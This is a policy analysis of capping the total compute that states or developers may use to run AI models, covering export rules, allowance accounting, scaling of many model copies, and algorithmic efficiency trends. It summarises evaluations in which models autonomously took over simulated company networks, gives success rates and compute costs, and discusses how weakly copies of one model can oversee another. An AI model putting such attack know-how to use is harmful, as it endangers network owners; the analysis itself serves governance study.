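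The threshold also suits training better than deployment because it counts chips only within a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads and replicate data as one system. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 750 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites without triggering it. Those 75,000 chips would be of little use for training one large model, but they could run 300,000 independent copies of a finished one. BIS can respond by notifying a supplier that particular shipments need a licence. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social-media users see, depends on what the computing is for, as a use budget with exemptions would.

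| Provision | TPP | H100-equivalents | Copies at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, ordinary country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, country with security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, one validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 1.3 million |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 6,800 |
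| November 2026 rule, licence threshold | 12 million | 750 | 3,000 |

The November rule may face legal challenges. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to change that. It then issued the rule without the Act in force, and now claims that an October 2023 rule already covered such services. That claim exposes data-centre owners to penalties for business they had thought lawful.

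Enforcement is uncertain too. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't yet cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but doubts that the Commerce Department will apply the rule firmly.

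Even so, early reports suggest some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relays reports from Reuters and Bloomberg that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that Asian data centres have spare capacity. Those reports cover only the first weeks, when data centres might simply have been cautious about taking Chinese customers.

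The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, described three benefits for Washington of leaving the rental market open: it could observe what Chinese technology companies were doing, American cloud firms kept their customers, and the government retained leverage for later. That leverage also matters for a deployment budget, because a government can cut off rented computing in a day but has little control over a chip once it is in the buyer's country.

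### Who is charged for the use

China's total would depend heavily on how an agreement treats remote access. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, with about 1 million of them, a little under a quarter, abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute forecast 8.8 million for 2027, with 2.8 million abroad. It was still calling for tighter limits on cloud access at the time, so the 2027 figure probably doesn't account for the November rule. ChinaTalk's model puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026.

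China's total for 2026 would be 3.6 million chips if an agreement counted them by location and 4.6 million if it counted them by renter. The choice would also affect how much the countries hosting the rented chips had left for their own use.

Suppose an American company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese company, which uses them to run a French developer's model for customers in Brazil. An agreement could count this use against the budget of Malaysia, the United States, China or France.

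Counting the compute against the budget of Malaysia, the host country, would be easiest to check, because its officials can enter the building. Malaysia's trade minister also said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But this one data centre holds twice the allocation that the Diffusion Rule gave an ordinary country, and Malaysia would be using its budget on work for foreigners. Host countries might respond by refusing foreign customers or charging them for the allowance.

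Counting use against the chips' owner would be almost as simple, because purchase records identify the owner. This would count much of the world's use against the American budget, since a few American cloud companies own a large share of the chips. It would also let a state rent as much compute as it liked from owners in other countries.

The Chinese renter decides what to run and how many copies to start, so counting the compute against the renter's budget comes closest to counting it against whoever controls the AI labour. This is also the hardest rule to apply, because a renter may be a subsidiary or a middleman. The November rule is therefore based on the ultimate parent company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the licence requirement also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries.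 If a data centre can't or won't identify its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. An agreement could create a similar incentive by counting the compute against the owner's budget whenever nobody can identify the renter.

Counting a model's use against its developer's budget would suit a model like Claude or ChatGPT, but not an open-weight one. If the French developer has published its weights, it has no records of other companies' use and no way to stop it. Counting all this use against the developer would penalize publishing, while counting none of it would let a developer avoid its budget by publishing the weights and leaving other companies to run them. A budget for developers therefore has to count the use of an open-weight model against whoever operates it. Open-weight models are less of a problem for a budget for states, because every computation takes place on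 somebody's chips, and a country's allowance can cover those chips whatever model they run.

None of these rules would count the compute against Brazil's allowance, even though Brazilian companies benefit from it. A state that had used up its allowance could likewise buy finished work from abroad. This would not break a worldwide cap if every chip counted once in some country's total, because the sellers would have less allowance left for themselves. But it would weaken a cap meant to prevent any one state from commanding too large an AI workforce.

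### Dividing a total among states

Negotiators would have to divide the total among countries, and different formulas give very different results. Suppose they froze the world's stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly Epoch AI's count at the time of ChinaTalk's April estimate. Shares based on chip sales since 2022 would give the United States about 14 million and China 2 million. Shares based on population would give the United States about 840,000, a cut of 94%, while China would get 3.4 million and India 3.6 million. The United States would probably reject shares based on population, and countries with few chips have little reason to accept shares based on past sales.

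The rule for charging use also matters if a budget is divided by existing shares of compute. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's compute instead of a tenth, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China would therefore want negotiators to count chips by who rents them when setting its share, but by where they are located when measuring its compliance.

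The Diffusion Rule gave every ordinary country the same chip allowance, which came to one H100 for about every 29,000 people in India and one for every 27 in Estonia. Equal allowances suit an exporter that mainly wants to keep large clusters from being built outside its allies, but they would be hard to defend as a fair way to divide a common limit.

States could instead agree on a ratio. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship tonnage in a 5:5:3 ratio. The treaty set fixed totals and bound the countries that wrote it, unlike the 50% condition on chip sales to China. Japan resented its smaller share and later left the system. An AI agreement that fixed an American lead would invite the same resentment, and might last only as long as China thought it could not do better outside it.

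Allowances could also be tradable. A state that used half of its allowance could sell the rest, so the total would stay the same while the chips went to whoever valued them most. Trading would make a strict initial division easier to accept, but rich countries could buy enough allowance to run the large AI workforces that the agreement was supposed to prevent. The parties could address this by limiting how much any one state may buy.

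### Production caps and data-centre bans

A cap on chip production, an option in the MIRI draft, avoids the division among states at first, because it applies to the factories. If production stays constant, the stock eventually settles at a level that depends on how long chips last:

long-run chip stock = yearly production × average life of a chip

If chips last five years, keeping the world's stock at 20 million H100-equivalents would limit production to 4 million a year, only twice what Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Even holding the stock at that level would require a drastic cut in production. Shrinking it would take longer, because most of today's chips are new and won't wear out for years.

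A production cap has to account for chip speed, since manufacturers could otherwise meet a limit on the number of chips by making faster ones. Every important producer also has to agree to it. China's share is still small. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia ships, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. But Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. If China stayed out, a cap on everyone else would raise China's share each year.

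A ban on new data centres would be a cruder limit on total compute. Officials can easily see a building site, but owners of existing data centres could still raise utilisation and replace old chips with faster ones that use the same power. If a country froze its power supply for AI and its next chips did twice as much work per watt, its capacity would still double as it replaced worn-out chips.

A ban in one country would also send some construction abroad. American companies already run large data centres in other countries, and a domestic ban would not stop them from sending new chips there. Those chips could serve American customers over the internet, so the ban might reduce the number of data centres in the United States much more than the use of AI there. A use budget that counted computation against the renter's limit would include this work wherever the chips were.

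## How much more many copies can do than one

Halving a country's chips halves the number of copies of a model it can run, but it may not halve what those copies can achieve. A hundred copies serving separate customers do a hundred times the work of one, but a hundred copies attacking the same computer system may achieve no more than ten if ten are enough, and nothing if the attack is beyond the model's ability. How much a cap on total inference would reduce a danger therefore depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies.

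### Repeated attempts at one task

The simplest case is a task that needs only one success, such as breaking into a particular network. If k copies each try it independently, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

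For a large developer, a cap would rarely change the result. The developer in the first section's example runs 2.4 million copies, and a cap at a tenth of that would leave it 240,000. Suppose each copy tries once at a task that works one time in 100,000. The capped developer would have a 91% chance of at least one success, and the uncapped one would almost certainly succeed. If the task works one time in a million, the chances are 21% with the cap and 91% without it. The cap makes a large difference only when each try's chance of success is about that low, and even then the capped developer could reach 91% by having each copy try ten times, so the cap would delay success but not prevent it.

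### The simulated network attack

For some cyberattacks, p is already far higher than 1%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. If p is 30%, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

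Ten attempts take little compute. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. At the example's 10^12 FLOP per token, ten runs at that limit need 10^21 FLOP, which the example's developer spends on inference in about eight seconds. If a cap cut the developer's inference compute to a tenth, the same runs would use about 80 seconds' worth.

The 97% is uncertain because ten runs give only a rough estimate of p. Three successes in ten runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts could be as low as 50% or close to 100%. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a failed attempt might lead the defenders to close the gap it had used, which would make later attempts less likely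 to succeed. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them, and that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The 30% also applies to only one particular network. Suppose a model always broke into 30% of a large set of networks and never into the rest. Ten attempts at each network would then succeed at only 30% of them, the same as one attempt. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and gaps, so the success rate of ten attempts across real networks is probably between 30% and 97%.

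Running more copies doesn't help when p is zero. AISI has a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", which the same model could not complete in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. On the company network, two or three runs of the older version would have been about as good as one run of the newer. The older version never completed Cooling Tower, so there is no success rate to base the same estimate on. Its failures don't prove that p is exactly zero, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. But on Cooling Tower, improving the model helped more than a few extra attempts could have.

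### Which tasks reward more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on a much larger scale, with models that are now long out of date. The models made up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, and 250 at each of a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it fixed 56% of them at least once, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

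If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 27 attempts would have fixed 99% of them. But 44% were still unfixed after 250 attempts, so the chance must have varied widely between faults and been close to zero for many. Using the average success rate in the formula can therefore greatly overstate the benefit of running more copies. In an extreme case, none of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

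Extra attempts also help little if nobody can tell which one worked. The software faults came with automatic tests, so a correct fix was easy to find among 250 candidates. For a set of mathematics problems without such tests, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to choose one answer, the same increase in attempts raised the score at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

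Cyberattacks, computer code and formal proofs are easy to check. An attacker, for example, knows when it has control of a machine. It is much harder to tell which of a thousand political speeches will change minds, or which of a thousand scientific proposals is worth a year's work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that extra compute helped recent models most where an agent could check its own work, and that on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token allowance.

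### One long attempt or ten short ones

An operator with a fixed amount of compute must choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. No model completed the company-network attack until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens. Ten copies with 10 million tokens each would all have failed, while a single run with the same total of 100 million tokens succeeded 30% of the time.

Agents need more compute for tasks that take people longer. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that each doubling of tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage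 points. The average run with a 50 million token limit cost around $10. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same steady gain in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with no sign of levelling off.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them equally among ten shorter attempts. It estimated how often the long attempt would succeed, and how often at least one of the ten would, for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

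| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts start to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
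| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Splitting the tokens helped a lot on the two benchmarks that ask questions, and little on the three that require a model to build up its work step by step. The measure also makes short attempts look better than they are, because it counts a task as solved if any of the ten is right and assumes that somebody can tell which. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, further tries within one run raised the score by 25 percentage points, compared with 9 points without this feedback.

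On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting their compute across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although this comparison used only 12 problems. If this trend continues, an operator under a cap on total compute could run fewer copies for longer and lose little on difficult tasks.

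### Dividing one job among several agents

Copies can also share out the parts of a job. The most they can gain follows from Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use for machines with several processors:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Here n is the number of agents and f is the share of the work they can do at the same time. If f is 95%, even a million agents can't finish the job more than 20 times as fast as one. If f is 50%, they can at most halve the time.

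Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had a coding job with 20 parts. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. In one experiment, the researchers assigned the parts in advance, so the agents had little to coordinate. Teams gained almost nothing on the serial jobs. On the parallel ones, they typically worked about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, while the law's limit for five agents is 3.6 times. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the limit than teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

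Amdahl's law leaves out communication overhead. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) accounted for it in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving teams and single agents the same amount of compute. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The agents in a team either worked separately and had a program merge their results, took work from a coordinator, debated each other, or combined debate with a coordinator. The table compares the teams' scores with a single agent's on five of the six benchmarks.

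| Benchmark | Worst team structure | Best team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Software faults | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides well because several agents can search company filings and news at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short chain of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents and used up its tokens on messages between them.

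Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone, since the losses from coordination then outweighed the gains. The statistical model behind this threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The pattern still fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that better models gain less from running more copies. Because Kim and colleagues held compute constant, their results describe an operator that has reached its cap and must divide its compute among copies. They don't show what happens when each extra copy brings extra compute, as it does for an operator without a cap.

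Larger teams can also use more tokens per agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use by agents building web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight and rose after that, as coordination took up more of the work.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Many copies could also vote on an answer or check each other's work, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of N similar ones is worth:

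effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the copies' answers. If ρ is 0.1, a million copies count as about ten independent ones, and adding another million changes almost nothing.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in teams of up to 30 agents that answered a question, read one another's answers and then revised their own. Thirty debating agents produced about as much variety as 1.2 independent ones on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, the figure was about 6 for agents that revised without reading one another's real answers. Changing how the debating agents communicated didn't remove the limit, but mixing models from different developers raised it. Most of the models were small and open-weight, so the numbers may differ for the most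 capable systems.

This ceiling doesn't apply to labour in general, because a million copies doing separate jobs don't need to disagree with each other. But it affects oversight, because a thousand copies of a model reviewing another copy's work give a developer much less assurance than a thousand different reviewers would.

Evidence on very large teams is scarce. Bertalanič and Fortuna mention a 2025 study in which Qian and colleagues scaled teams past 1,000 agents and found that the gains levelled off. The Hugging Face incident involved a group of similar size, but it was not designed as an experiment. No result described here involves a team close in size to a capped developer's 240,000 copies.

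### Research and the square-root rule

AI research mixes work that divides easily with work that doesn't. Agents can test a hundred variations of a training method side by side, but they may also duplicate one another's work, or have to wait for a result before they know what to try next. Economists who study growth often allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one:

research output = labour^λ

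If the exponent λ (lambda) is 0.5, 100 times as many copies produce 10 times as much research. They produce 4 times as much if λ is 0.3 and about 40 times as much if it is 0.8. A cap that cut the number of research copies by 90% would reduce research output by 68% if λ is 0.5, by 50% if it is 0.3, and by 84% if it is 0.8.

The right value of λ is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a square root for research compute as a whole, and Phil Trammell's doubts about millions of virtual researchers imply a low λ. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the number of independent answers grew with an exponent of about 0.25 when agents worked on the same mathematics problem without debating. At that rate, 100 times as many agents would give roughly three times as many independent answers. The exponent for research is probably higher, because researchers don't all work on the same question.

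The formula applies to the number of copies, not to their speed. A copy that works 100 times as fast completes 100 times as many steps, including steps that must be done in order. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies at 100 times the usual speed use the same compute as 100,000 copies at the usual speed. With λ at 0.5, the smaller, faster group would do ten times as much research. A budget in FLOP would therefore give a developer a reason to run fewer, faster copies for research. However, chips that serve each copy faster usually serve fewer copies at once and do less work in total.

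People also disagree about whether labour limits AI research at all. Experiments take chips and time however many agents are available to plan them. By Amdahl's law, if planning, coding and analysis take half of a project's time and experiments the other half, unlimited agents could at most double its pace. If experiments take only a tenth of the time, the limit is a tenfold speedup. People who expect faster progress reply that the share isn't fixed, because better researchers choose their experiments more carefully, learn from smaller ones and catch errors before they waste a training run. The history of AI companies is a poor guide because they expanded staff and computing power together, so the two effects are hard to separate.

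The effect of a deployment budget depends on whether labour or experiments limit research. If labour is the limit, a cap on inference would slow research, though proportionally less than it cut the number of copies. If experiments are the limit, the cap would mostly remove agents that were waiting for results, and a developer that moved the freed chips to experiments might speed up its research.

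### Extra inference in place of training

Extra inference on a single request can also substitute for training compute, as the first section explained. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference per request improves performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute. Adding more inference beyond that usually doesn't help. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the inference has the same effect as 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. These figures roughly match Ord's rule of thumb.

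The estimates draw partly on experiments, including those of Brown and colleagues, in which a model made many attempts and a program picked the best, so they apply mainly where good answers are easy to recognise. Recent tests confirm that the value of extra compute varies a great deal. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, while going from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3.

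A developer capped at a tenth of its inference could run 240 copies with 1,000 times the usual compute, and each would perform like a model trained with about 100 times the compute. On a coding problem that justified 100,000 times the usual compute, one copy would use about 42% of the allowance. The cap would slow work on a single problem only at an extreme such as a million times the usual compute, where one copy would need about four times the whole allowance and the developer would have to run it at a quarter of the speed.

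Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count heavy inference towards training thresholds. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of the normal 10^11. They would treat it as a 10^26 FLOP model, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. They describe the increase in inference compute as three orders of magnitude, but it is four, which is beyond the range in which they expect most tasks to benefit. Their rule would cover a small number of powerful requests that a cap on total inference compute would miss. But it applies to the compute used per request, so a developer could still serve any number of ordinary requests.

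### Where numbers matter

The number of copies matters most for harms made up of many separate tasks. If a model needs 3.3 runs on average to take over an undefended network like AISI's, each success uses about 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The earlier hacking example assumed close to this much compute per attack (ten copies working for a week), so its estimate of more than a million attacks a year under the cap is plausible for networks as weakly defended as AISI's. Attacks of this kind and the replacement of workers both grow in proportion to the number of copies, so a cap that cuts the fleet to a tenth of its size removes about nine-tenths of the harm, as long as there would have been enough demand to keep the larger fleet busy.

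An attack on one valuable target needs only ten or a few hundred attempts if the model has a reasonable chance of success per attempt and can tell when it has succeeded. Any commercial developer's budget would allow that many. Good defences would do more than a compute limit to prevent such an attack, because they lower the chance of success per attempt and can make each failure damaging to the attacker.

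The earlier estimates showed that mass persuasion and a seizure of power could each need fewer copies than the cap allows. Writing more versions of a message would help persuasion little, because nobody can quickly tell which version works.

AI research falls between these cases. Capping the number of copies that do research would slow it by a smaller proportion than the cut, and perhaps hardly at all if experiments are the main limit on progress. For tasks still beyond the model, such as Cooling Tower in April 2026, the number of copies made no visible difference. The danger came with the newer checkpoint, which would probably have needed no more than ten attempts.

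## How long a fixed budget keeps its meaning

The number of copies a cap allows depends on how much compute each copy uses, and developers keep reducing that amount. They train smaller models to match larger ones, design models that use only some of their weights for each token, and reuse calculations on text a model has already read. A budget fixed in FLOP therefore allows more labour each year, even if no model becomes more capable.

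### The arithmetic

If the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed budget allows

work after t years = work today × g^t

If the work done per unit of compute triples each year, a fixed budget allows 27 times as much work after three years. With sixfold annual growth, it allows 216 times as much. The capped developer in the earlier examples could run 240,000 copies on the day the cap began. Three years later it could run 6.5 million at the lower rate or 52 million at the higher one. It could again run 2.4 million copies, as it did before the cap, after about 25 months at the lower rate or 15 months at the higher one.

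### What the estimates measure

None of the best-known estimates directly measures the FLOP a model needs to finish a task, and several concern training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a set score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

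A later Epoch AI paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate has a wide range because the main method depends on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. A simpler method in the appendix gave a range from twofold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could shift them by almost a factor of ten.

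*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI's governance team, gives a much higher figure. For each level of ability, it measures how fast the least training compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a level already reached, with help from existing models and their outputs. One critic pointed out that, in one version of the analysis, the results for individual levels ranged from almost no progress to 19,000-fold a year. The author's own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

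When a model takes less compute to train, the compute needed to run it doesn't fall by as much. Compute per token grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a new model that matches an old one's performance using a sixth of the training compute should need about 40% as much compute per token. It may also need more tokens. MIRI compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token.

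*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures prices, which are closer to the cost of running a model. It multiplies the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better software, the paper looks at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because many companies can host them. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, it finds that prices fell about threefold a year.

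That threefold figure is probably the best available guide to how fast a FLOP budget would erode, but it is rough, with 90% intervals running from about 1.4 to 7.9. It also covers only the models that offered the best value when they were released. Across all open-weight models, there was no software gain on one benchmark of science questions. But a developer short of compute would choose the efficient models, so the threefold figure is more relevant to a cap.

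Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported a faster fall in September 2026. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 answered a science question at a certain standard for $0.30 in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna met the same standard for $0.0004. The fall averaged 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when models first reached a score and 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Part of the early fall may come from a temporary premium that disappears once rivals catch up, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the cost of producing the same ability needn't fall as fast as its price.

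Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by looking at the whole range of models on sale instead of the cheapest. List prices per token at a given capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline per completed task, but this is only weak evidence against Emberson and Roodman's result. The per-task data cover 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, and Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all the earlier months.

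| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Rough fall in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a set score | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a set capability | About 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| MIRI | Least training compute to match an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold | 4- to 8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a set score | 5- to 10-fold | About 3-fold |
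| Emberson and Roodman | Price of a set score, cheapest model | 13-fold | Unknown |
| Zhu | List price per token at a set capability | 1.7-fold | Unknown |

The last column applies the square-root rule to the three training estimates and leaves out changes in the number of tokens per task. Most of its figures lie between 2 and 4. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy 8 to 64 times as much work after three years.

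### Better chips and better software

Better chips would loosen a limit on spending, electricity or the number of chips, but they don't erode a FLOP budget in the same way, because the extra operations count against it.

Faster memory and connections don't raise a chip's peak FLOP/s, but they raise utilisation, so the chip produces more tokens. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A cap on peak speed would not account for this gain, but a cap on operations performed would account for much of it, because better-utilised chips perform more operations. Some of the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software may also come from these hardware improvements.

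The budget must also specify how to count operations at different precisions. A developer can often run a model on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones with little loss of quality. A budget in TPP, which counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, would then allow twice as many copies, while a plain count of operations would allow only as many as before.

### Rising costs at the frontier

The price of a given score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This happened because the best models are larger and reason for longer. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best score rises tenfold.

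This trend reduces the work a budget allows. Suppose the capped developer always uses the newest model at full effort. If its cost per question triples each year while chips get 30% cheaper, its compute per question rises about 4.3-fold, and the same budget covers less than a quarter as many questions. If the cost rises 18-fold, the budget covers about one twenty-sixth as many.

The effect of the cap depends on the work, because the developer can choose a model for each job. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year, a company that answers customer complaints can keep using a model that is good enough and run three times as many copies each year. A company that needs the newest abilities can run fewer copies until more efficient models catch up. At the same rate, an ability that needs 4.3 times as much compute as its predecessor would take about 16 months to fall to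 the predecessor's original level, and one that needs 26 times as much would take about three years.

A fixed cap would therefore loosen quickly for routine work that current models can already do. This is a serious weakness because the harms a total cap does most to prevent, such as rapid replacement of workers, come from large volumes of routine work.

### A scheduled reduction

The simplest remedy is to lower the budget each year by a factor written into the agreement. If negotiators expected efficiency to triple every year, they would cut the FLOP limit to a third of the previous year's, and the amount of work allowed would stay about the same. After three years, the developer with 240,000 copies could run only about 8,900 copies of the original model, but it could still run 240,000 if it had adopted software 27 times as efficient.

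Negotiators would need to estimate the rate of progress in advance, and errors would compound. If they assumed a threefold improvement each year and the true rate was sixfold, the budget would allow 8 times as much work as they intended after three years. If the true rate was twofold, it would allow only 30% as much. They could also mistake the 13-fold annual fall in prices for a fall in the compute needed for the same work. That would cut the budget about 2,200-fold in three years, leaving roughly one-eightieth of the intended work if software improved only threefold a year.

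Progress may be too uneven for any fixed rate to fit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in pre-training efficiency, in log terms, to the switch to the transformer architecture, which modern language models use. The gains were also much smaller in small training runs. Prices have also moved in steps. Zhu found that half of the change in the price index came in February and September 2025, and that the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

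A schedule is hard to manipulate once it is in force because it doesn't depend on anyone's reports. Companies would lobby for a low assumed rate during the negotiations. They could also run as much work as possible just before each cut and store the results, such as training data or finished software. The schedule would be hardest on universities and small firms that lacked the latest methods, and would reward developers for keeping their methods secret.

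### An agency that resets the limit

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. Aguirre concedes that if the same held for the most capable systems, a limit on compute would not be useful for long. At that rate, after three years his limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow what takes about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP today. He would keep his per-system limits adjustable, and an agency could adjust a total budget in the same way.

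To adjust the limit, the agency would have to measure how much compute the best available methods need for a fixed set of tasks. It could run the tasks itself on each developer's most efficient system and count the operations. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a budget reset once a year would allow three times the intended work just before each reset, while quarterly resets would keep the excess to about 32%. With sixfold annual improvement, the excess under quarterly resets would reach about 57%. Aguirre also describes chips that stop unless their user renews a licence for a set amount of time, FLOP or tokens. If each licence covered only a little work, the agency could bring in a new limit within days.

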